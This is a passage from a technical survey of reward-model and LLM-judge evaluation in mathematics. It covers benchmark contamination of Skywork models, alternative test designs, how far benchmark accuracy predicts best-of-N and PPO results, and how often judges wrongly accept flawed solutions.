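The two models in the middle rows, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, were trained on the same 26 million comparisons. The Llama version is 10 points ahead on RM-Bench, although its base model is about a year older. On RewardBench 2 maths, whose prompts were new in June 2025, it leads by one question. This looks like the effect of exposure to the older tests during training, but the evidence is mixed. The Llama version is also 17 points ahead on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, which were just as new. A model built on Gemma 2 9B with the same data scored 86.1% on RM-Bench, so Qwen may have been a poor base for this data.

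### The five repeated letters

Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, thought Skywork's results were too good to be true. The 40M version came first among the open reward models on all seven benchmarks in Skywork's paper, although scores on some of those benchmarks are almost unrelated. Skywork hadn't released the training data, so Wang looked for an indirect test.

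JudgeBench's knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in "KKKKK". This probably helped the benchmark's developers extract the answers automatically. It has nothing to do with which answer is correct, and each answer also gives its letter elsewhere. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, then scored five Skywork models on the 154 pairs:

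| Skywork model | Original | Letters removed | Drop, in points | Share of its lead over guessing lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 19% |
| V2 Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1, from 2024 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2, from 2024 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 60% |

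The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, because those models share a base model and most of their training data. The 40M version was nine pairs ahead of the other model with the template and five pairs behind without it. Its additional training data seems to have taught it to rely on the template.

The edit isn't completely neutral, though. Skywork released the v0.1 model's training data in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench came out, and that model still lost 5.5 points. This may be because a scalar model computes its reward at the last token, and the edit removed the text just before it. The 2024 models also lost a larger share of their lead over guessing than the 40M version did, but their lead was small, so those shares are very uncertain.

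None of this proves that the 40M version was trained on JudgeBench, since it could have learned the format from other questions with the same instruction. If it had memorised the test questions, it could probably still have recognised them after the edit, which left most of the text unchanged. Wang concludes only that the model was "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data.

The test also doesn't cover maths. On JudgeBench's 56 maths pairs, the 40M version and its sister model each got 50 right, so the additional data gave no advantage there for overlap to explain. On RewardBench 2 maths, the 40M version got ten more questions right than its sister. This gain may be real progress, although Land and Bikel found signs of overlap or excessive tuning in the sister model too.

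Wang works on competing reward models. He is the first author of the work behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which scored 65.8% on JudgeBench in Skywork's comparison. Models trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later dataset in the same series, scored 73.7% on JudgeBench and 82.4% on RM-Bench, well below the 40M version. Working on competing models gives him a reason to look for faults, but anyone can repeat his test because the models and the benchmark are public.

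He also objected that Skywork hadn't used the models to train a policy. A later version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* does this. A policy trained with the ordinary Llama version averaged 40.9 on four general chatbot tests, compared with 34.4 for the better of two older Skywork reward models. On comparisons that Skywork kept private, the same reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. Those results make it unlikely that the family's scores are mostly memorisation. But Skywork didn't report either test for the 40M version, which Wang suspected most.

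### An earlier overlap with RewardBench

Skywork's data had been questioned before. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models trained on about 80,000 comparisons, one of which took first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert then reported, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, that 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts shared a run of at least seven words with the training data. Of these, 530 were maths or coding prompts, including 233 of the benchmark's 447 maths prompts.

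The main source was Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it write the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the test prompts and that the model reproduced them. If so, Skywork could have ended up with those prompts without taking them directly from the benchmark.

Seven shared words are weak evidence of a copied maths problem, because many different problems contain phrases like "find the sum of all positive integers". The overlap was in the prompts. Magpie Ultra had its own answers, ranked by another reward model, so training on it wouldn't have shown a model which of RewardBench's answers was correct.

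Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed about 5,000 comparisons and retrained both models. The models' overall scores rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% and from 93.8% to 94.3%, as did their Reasoning scores. 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data, but removing those as well made almost no difference. So the overlap can't explain why the models scored so well. The researchers suggest that the removed comparisons may have rewarded different qualities from the ones RewardBench measures.

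Choosing data that happens to suit a benchmark is harder to rule out. The same team raised the larger model's score to 96.8% with further filtering, and wrote that they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

### What a word filter can miss

For the second family, Skywork removed every comparison that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt in any of the benchmarks. The developers later searched for shorter matches, down to five words, in the answers as well as the prompts. They used a language model to discard common phrases that matched by coincidence, and report that none of the remaining matches was real contamination. The check is fairly thorough, but outsiders can't repeat it without the data.

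Any filter of this kind can miss a paraphrase. For example, "An $80 jacket is reduced by a quarter, and then a tax of 10% applies" restates the problem about the $80 coat with 25% off and 10% sales tax, but the two versions share no five consecutive words. Wang points out that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, or labelling them "a." instead of "A)", can also make the filter miss a match.

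Filtering the comparisons also does not remove what the base model has already learned. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models by letting them continue writing after they had answered a benchmark question. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (164 programming tasks), with the reference solutions, and 80% of GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

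RewardBench's coding pairs use the HumanEval tasks, so a reward model built on a base like ERNIE might recognise a correct program from memory. None of the four models reproduced any item from MATH-500, the set of 500 competition problems behind RewardBench's maths pairs and RewardMATH. But the matching rule was strict, and having seen a problem can help a model even if it can't reproduce it.

### New questions and private questions

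The most obvious remedy is to use questions that no model has seen, as Malik and colleagues did for RewardBench 2. *CoEval* (2026) shows why this helps. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then answered them all correctly, whereas GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini 81%. The small model's fall from 100% to 74% is far too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point gap between the models on the new questions could be due to chance.

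Even new questions can end up in training data once they are published. RewardBench 2 has been public since June 2025, so a reward model trained today may have learned from it. Maintainers can replace a benchmark's questions regularly, but someone has to check every new batch, and scores from different batches are comparable only if the batches are equally difficult or the older models are retested.

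Wang favours keeping some test data private, as the company Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards. This makes it much harder to train on the items, but it prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels the way Land and Bikel did in public benchmarks. Developers can also still raise their best score on a private test by submitting many versions of a model. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, to a test with 183 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 76% by luck.

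Lambert's more immediate proposal is for leaderboards to show whether each model's training data is public. He added a flag to RewardBench for models known to have trained on the overlapping Skywork data, but such a flag gives developers a reason to keep their data secret. Labelling models by openness would avoid this, although it wouldn't show which models with private data had trained on the test items.

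### Altered questions

A third remedy is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the score falls, as in Wang's edit. For maths, a more demanding version would change the numbers. If the coat costs $120 and the discount is 30%, the correct total is $92.40, and the total with the tax wrongly calculated on the original price is $96. A reward model that had only memorised the old answer would have no advantage, while one that could follow the calculation should do as well as before.

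It is hard to tell how much of a drop in score is due to familiarity with the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment with 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed slightly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have been tuned to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Wang's test has the advantage of comparing sister models on the same edit, but a developer who knows which edits to expect can train on edited items too.

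### Questions on which reward models disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, let the reward models' own scores determine the test. They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models $A$ and $B$, they then looked for the pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy:

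$$D = \Big|\big[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)\big]-\big[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

In one case, the prompt is a question about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. The ordinary Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, while ArmoRM scored them 0.596 and 0.745. The discrepancy is the difference between the two models' score gaps, $|0.588 - (-0.149)| \approx 0.74$. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the referee, chose the longer answer, so ArmoRM won.

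Ten such cases for each of the 45 pairs of reward models make 450 in total, far fewer to label than the 10,000 possible comparisons. Developers can't easily prepare for the test, because the cases depend on which models are being compared. The ranking barely changed when the researchers repeated the procedure with other prompts and answers.

The Skywork model came last, agreeing with the referee in 24.9% of its cases. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%, although it scores 8 points lower on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks may overestimate the newer model's performance on unfamiliar material.

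This is weak evidence about maths. Both lemming answers correctly say that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, and the referee preferred the more detailed one. Its instructions list accuracy as one of seven criteria, along with qualities such as clarity and depth. Its preferences aren't unusual, since the majority vote of three researchers agreed with it on 94.5% of the 200 cases they judged. But some of the prompts began as maths problems with known answers, and rewriting them made those answers unusable. A reward model that had learned not to favour elaborate answers, which helps on RM-Bench, could disagree with the referee on many of these cases without misjudging any calculations.

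Each model's percentage also depends on which other models competed. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, the referee must agree with one of them, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. Even if all ten models were excellent, some would score well below 50%, so 24.9% doesn't mean the Skywork model is wrong about three quarters of ordinary answers. The competition also left out the 40M version, so its results don't show whether Wang was right about that model.

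## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

A reward model can score well without exploiting flaws in the benchmark and still be of little help. Developers use reward models to pick answers and train policies, so a benchmark is useful to them only if higher-scoring models do these jobs better. In maths, the evidence that they do is fairly good for picking answers but much weaker for training.

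### Picking the best answer

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 by using 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven existing tests covering maths (GSM8K and MATH), programming (HumanEval+), difficult reasoning, factual questions, following instructions, and chat.

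A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the policy's average result when that model chose the answers. Scores in the maths domain predicted results on the two maths tests and the programming test especially well. The researchers checked that none of their prompts appeared in 20 widely used tests, so overlapping questions can't explain this.

The correlation is so high partly because the reward models vary so much in quality. Malik and colleagues list results for 17 of them, including three that they deliberately trained on flipped preferences. The correlation between the benchmark score and the best-of-16 result is 0.92 across all 17, but only 0.66 without those three. Someone choosing between decent reward models should expect a correlation closer to 0.66. For example, one model scored 66.7% on the benchmark and had a best-of-16 average of 50.0, while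 another scored only 55.6% but averaged 51.5.

The researchers also deliberately chose a weak policy. They had tried three stronger ones, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing between the answers mattered less, and the results showed little about the reward models. The correlation may therefore be lower for the stronger policies that people actually use.

### Beating a majority vote

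When answers end in a number, a developer can choose between them by majority vote instead of using a reward model. Suppose a policy attempts the discounted coat problem eight times and gets $66 five times, $68 twice and $70 once. The vote correctly picks $66. A reward model that gives the $70 solution the highest score would pick that one, so the developer would do better without it.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared 12 reward models with a majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in maths, wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven tests. These are some of the average results:

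| How the solution is chosen | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect choice | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.6% |

Only three of the 12 reward models beat the vote. All three come from the Qwen team, which also made the policy and wrote the paper, and two of them are ten times the size of the policy. The best one gained 3.1 points out of a possible 8.5.

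Benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to usefulness here. Math-Shepherd had done very well on RewardBench's maths pairs, but it did worse than a method that needs no reward model. On RewardMATH, Math-Shepherd was 34 points behind what seems to be the Skywork model in the table, but the gap shrank to 0.6 points when the two models were used to choose among eight solutions from a strong policy.

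General reward models have the same difficulty. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them, including ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, on ten solutions to each of 500 competition problems. With most policies, the reward models improved on the majority vote by less than 5 points, and with Qwen2.5-3B all four did worse.

Li and colleagues found that the vote did better on problems that were easy for the policy, and the reward models did better on hard ones. On an easy problem, most solutions agree on the right answer, so the vote rarely fails, but a reward model fails if it overrates a single wrong solution. On a hard problem, the right answer may appear only once or twice, so the vote will usually miss it, but a reward model can still find it.

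When the policy writes more solutions, the reward model has more chances to give a high reward to a wrong one. Li and colleagues looked at the wrong solution with the highest reward for each problem and found that its final answer was usually one the policy had rarely given. They suggest that rare mistakes are unlike the ones in the reward models' training data.

A developer can also combine the two methods by adding the rewards of all the solutions that reach the same answer. If the five solutions ending in $66 get 0.6 each and the one ending in $70 gets 1.0, $66 wins by 3.0 to 1.0. Li and colleagues use this rule in a method that generates solutions in several rounds, starting each round from the beginnings of the most promising ones. With a process reward model and Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, it solved 67% of the competition problems, compared with 57% for the vote and 62% for ordinary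 best-of-N sampling. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra rounds.

LLM judges haven't done much better. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduce JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a judge improves a policy's results. It covers ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and eight policies. Each policy writes ten answers to a question. One of them is its default answer, which it produces by always taking the most likely next token. The score is

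$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{perfect}} - p_{\text{default}}}$$

where each $p$ is the policy's result when the judge chooses the answer, when the policy gives its default answer, or when the choice is perfect. If the policy gets 60% by default and 80% with perfect choices, a judge that raises it to 64% has a score of 0.2. The best judge averaged 0.177 over maths, programming and instruction following, and the best scalar reward model averaged 0.113.

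No judge reliably beat majority voting on the maths tests. On grade-school problems, only two judges, both with 70 billion parameters, substantially improved on the vote, and only for fairly weak policies. On the hardest competition problems, only one judge did. Voting is less practical for programs, since two correct programs rarely match word for word, but most judges usually chose programs that were worse than the policy's default answer.

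JETTS also separates judges that score similarly on RewardBench. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic are only 4 points apart on RewardBench but score 0.039 and 0.177 on JETTS. Zhou and colleagues suggest that style helps the smaller judge on RewardBench, where the two answers often come from different models. All ten judges are older than RM-R1 and similar models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so newer judges may well beat the vote more often.

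### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Best-of-N results are an imperfect measure of usefulness because they usually count only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues trained two process reward models with different labels. For the first, they had a language model continue each solution eight times from every step, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. They trained the second on people's judgements of each step.

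The model with automatic labels was slightly better at choosing between eight solutions (65.9% against 64.9%) but much worse at finding the first wrong step in a solution (40.1 against 56.5). This could happen if the policy sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. A reward model should reject such a solution, but doing so may lower its best-of-N score.

Many process reward models miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In 94 such competition solutions, Math-Shepherd found the error 12.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Several of the weaker models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models base their scores mostly on the final answer.

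### Training a policy

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training it with DPO on the same kind of preference data raised this to 60.3. The table compares the PPO results with those from best-of-16 sampling, which cover a different set of tests:

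| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or both datasets | 9 | 49.8–68.7% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

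The benchmark score helps identify very bad reward models, such as one that lowered the policy's average to 38.0. Above about 50%, the score stops being informative. The nine models in the first row differ by up to 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only up to 1.2 points. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6%.

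The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they were among the worst for training a policy. The top scorer raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

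Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training, so it is surprising that the difference matters so much. The evidence comes from three reward models and one policy, though the gap remained when the researchers repeated those runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original policy. They didn't test a reward model from a completely different family, such as Qwen, because using one whose tokens differ from the policy's is complicated. The results are also averages over nine tests, so they don't show whether the maths score predicts improvement in maths.

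Liu and colleagues tested RM-Bench with their four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and four policies, each trained by PPO with one of those reward models. They compared each reward model's accuracy in maths, code and safety with its policy's results in the same subject, which gave 12 data points. The correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up 7% of the time if there were no relationship. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21.

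Even if the 12 points were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench's correlation and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench's. These intervals overlap so much that the data can't establish which benchmark predicts better. The points aren't independent, because they come from only four reward models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match between the two rankings in one subject would happen by chance 4% of the time.

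The correlation also depends on which measure of accuracy is used. Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, arguing that the style of code varies less. This is plausible, but having several measures to choose from makes it easier to find a correlation. They call the correlation strong in their abstract and moderate in the main text, and "moderate" fits the evidence better.

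### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why accuracy predicts so little about training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but a policy also learns from the size of the gaps between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same reward to every answer the policy is likely to write, training changes the policy very little.

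Imagine that a policy answers the coat problem correctly 30% of the time and says $68 the other 70%. It almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers on the same scale, from −1 to 1:

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $66 (correct) | 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $68 (one mistake) | 70% | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Gibberish | almost never | −1.0 | 0.0 |

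Model A ranks all three pairs of answers correctly. Model B gets one pair wrong, because it scores gibberish higher than a solution with one mistake. On a benchmark made of these pairs, A would score 100% and B 67%.

For training, the relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the rewards of the policy's own answers are spread:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

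When the policy gives only two different answers, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the variance of the reward equals $p(1-p)$ times the square of the gap between their rewards. For model A, it is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0021$. For model B, it is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 2^2 = 0.84$, which is 400 times as large. The push towards the correct answer in each update is proportional to the gap itself, so it is 20 times as strong with model B. The policy would need 20 times as many updates of the same kind to learn the same amount from model A.

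Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\operatorname{Var}$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. For a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one that gives a single good answer a far higher reward than everything else. These proofs show that such reward models exist, but not how common they are.

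The researchers then tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using general chat prompts. They treated ArmoRM's rewards as the ground truth and made a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model by shrinking the gaps between those rewards without changing their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models. One of these ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but its variance was almost six times that of the perfectly accurate model. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the ordinary reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

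Across the six reward models, the policy's true improvement after one round had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model with the shrunken gaps, and it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner and sometimes began to make the policy worse.

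How much variance matters in practice depends on the training algorithm. Some algorithms, including the one that trained RM-R1, divide the rewards for each prompt by their spread. In the coat example, this would make models A and B equally useful for training. But it would also magnify irrelevant differences in A's rewards. If A added 0.1 for bold type, bold type would count as much as getting the right answer.

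Reward variance also depends on the policy, because it is calculated over the answers that the policy is likely to write. If another policy often wrote gibberish on the coat problem, model A would separate that policy's answers well. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but didn't produce the best policies because the reward model was inaccurate.

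Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer, however small the gaps are. This may be one reason RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the correct answer's lead of 0.01 is enough for best-of-N sampling to select it, but a policy would learn very little from such a small gap.

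### Which measurements predict results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement remained when they used the imperfect model's rewards instead of the true ones. For example, if the true rewards would raise the policy's average true reward from 1.0 to 3.0, and the imperfect ones raise it to 2.0, half of the improvement remains.

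They correlated this measure with the imperfect model's accuracy on RewardBench, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings:

| | Best-of-N | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy and overall results | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Maths accuracy and maths results | 0.61 | 0.15 |

With best-of-N sampling, maths accuracy was by far the best predictor of maths results. Accuracy in the other subjects had correlations with maths results of between 0.24 and 0.34. With PPO, no subject's accuracy predicted maths results well. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO trains on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one subject affects the others.

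The low figure for maths may also reflect weaknesses of the test, since accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs partly measures a preference for one style. The experiment uses another reward model's scores as its ground truth, so a better result in maths doesn't necessarily mean more correct solutions.

Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. Wen and colleagues compare this with a simple theory in which a reward is the true quality plus random noise, both following bell curves. Their equations simplify to a short formula. If the pairwise accuracy is $a$, the share of an increase in reward that reflects a real improvement is

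$$d = \cos^2(\pi a)$$

This is 10% for an accuracy of 60%, 50% for an accuracy of 75%, and 90% for an accuracy of 90%. Some of the reward models clearly deviated from this curve. Depending on what was treated as the truth, the policy's true quality either hardly ever fell as best-of-N sampling chose from more answers, or fell with nearly every imperfect model. Accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from those with a regular cause, such as a preference for elaborate answers.

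Better tests can improve the predictions somewhat. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the answers from the policy itself didn't consistently help. The most informative pairs contrasted a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N sampling, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO changes the policy more and so produces more answers near the top of the range. A maths benchmark for choosing a training reward might therefore need more wrong solutions that are nearly right.

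Frick and colleagues trained policies with different reward models, had users of a crowdsourcing platform compare the policies' responses, and checked which of 12 metrics across 12 domains best matched the users' preferences. This is closer to real use than treating a reward model's scores as the truth, but users' preferences are an uncertain guide to correctness in maths.

An average score can also hide weaknesses that a policy will exploit. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic scores, which give more weight to a reward model's weak areas, predict the trained policy's performance better than averages do. For example, a reward model could judge 95% of solutions correctly but repeatedly make one error that the policy learns to exploit.

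Other errors may do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises ranking accuracy for treating every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, when errors vary in how they affect training. In the coat example, model B's only error is to score gibberish above $68. This would lower its benchmark score by a third but hardly affect training, because the policy almost never writes gibberish.

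## What the errors mean for using a reward model as a grader

A policy might attempt the discounted coat problem four times and get $68, $70, $68 and $72, all of which are wrong. Best-of-N sampling would return one of these answers however good the reward model was, but a grader should reject all four. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench don't test whether a reward model can do this, because every item includes at least one correct answer.

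Batches without a correct answer are common on hard problems. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models check written proofs. One of its test sets has 29 competition problems with 16 proofs each, all by OpenAI's o3. Only 14 of the problems have a proof that earned at least 6 points out of 7. On the other 15, even a reward model that ranked the proofs perfectly would put a wrong one first.

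### Setting a pass mark

To grade with a scalar reward model, a developer has to choose a score above which an answer passes. Suppose the model scores the correct answer to one problem at 2.0 and the wrong answer at 0.5, and scores the correct answer to another problem at 0.3 and the wrong answer at −1.0. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but any pass mark that rejects the wrong answer at 0.5 also rejects the correct answer at 0.3, so no single pass mark grades all four correctly. Bradley–Terry training does not prevent this, because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

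A judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect" has no visible pass mark, but its prompt has much the same effect. Mahdavi and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters three different grading prompts. They tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, half of them correct and half wrong. Their published figures imply these acceptance rates:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that are correct |
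| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General prompt | 75% | 54% | 58% |
| Proof-grading prompt | 67% | 44% | 60% |
| Strict prompt | 16% | 8% | 65% |
| Proof-grading prompt, after training | 17% | 10% | 63% |

A judge that accepted solutions at random would get 50% in the last column. The strict prompt made the judge accept far fewer solutions, but barely made it better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training the judge by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-graded proofs had a similar effect. Some rejections of correct solutions may be justified, because "correct" here means only that the final number is right, and a strict judge might reasonably object to gaps in the argument. But accepting a solution with the wrong final number is always an error.

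Training helped more on a separate set of 204 human-graded proofs, where 54% of the proofs the judge accepted were correct, up from 23%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the judge learned to be stricter overall and to spot stylistic signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at the mathematics.

### Flawed proofs that passed

Stronger judges also accept wrong proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, grade 48 proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-OSS, a considerably weaker model, had written them, and every one contained a critical error. GPT-5 accepted seven. (It therefore judged 41 of 48 correctly, which is 85.4%, not the 87.2% that the paper prints.)

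The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 7% to 27%, and even that is too narrow because the proofs cover only two problems. GPT-5 did no better when the prompt included a correct solution, or when the majority of five verdicts decided the grade. If each verdict had independently had a 7 in 48 chance of being wrong, the majority vote should have let through only about one proof, so GPT-5 was evidently repeating the same mistakes.

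GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models are probably better graders. But *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark that extends to doctoral-level mathematics, reports that the frontier models of mid-2026 still missed critical errors in proofs. It also finds that the models best at writing proofs weren't always the best at checking them.

A model can score highly on proof-grading benchmarks and still make these errors. Mahdavi and colleagues report that leading models correctly grade more than 90% of the proofs in ProofBench, a set of competition proofs marked by experts. Some test sets also let a judge score well without following the argument. On the Open Proof Corpus, another collection of human-graded proofs, the researchers tried a rule that labels a proof correct only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. The rule was right 65% of the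 time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write correct proofs more often than the other models, tend to separate sections with hyphens.

Grading people's work seems to be harder still. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, converted them to text, and had experts mark them. Four language models then marked the same answers with a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme. Mao and colleagues count a mark as severely wrong if it is at least two points off, which usually means that the judge missed or invented a substantial step. They also had language models write 224 solutions in the style of students:

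| Judge | Severe errors on students' answers | Severe errors on model-written answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, none of the marks differed from the expert's by two points or more. With so small a sample, the true rate of such differences could still be as high as 6 or 7%, but that is far below the rate for any of the judges. So the marking scheme was clear enough to apply consistently.

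Of the 64 severe errors by Gemini 3 Pro that were examined, 26 involved deducting the wrong amount for a mistake, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about logical gaps, such as a missing condition. The other 18 were caused by skipped steps or unusual formatting. Some of the difference between the two columns may come from errors in transcribing the handwriting. But if the difference mostly reflects how students reason, benchmarks built from model-written answers overstate how well a judge would grade people's work.

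### Which way graders err

For some uses, a judge that is too strict does less damage than one that is too lenient. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks of maths, science and general reasoning. The judges were given the correct answer to each question. For the three best, 60 to 65% of the errors were false positives.

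If most of the answers are correct, that split between false positives and false negatives understates how lenient the judges are. The best judge was wrong about 10.5% of the time. If three quarters of the answers were correct and 62% of its errors were false positives, it would have accepted about 26% of the wrong answers and rejected about 5% of the correct ones.

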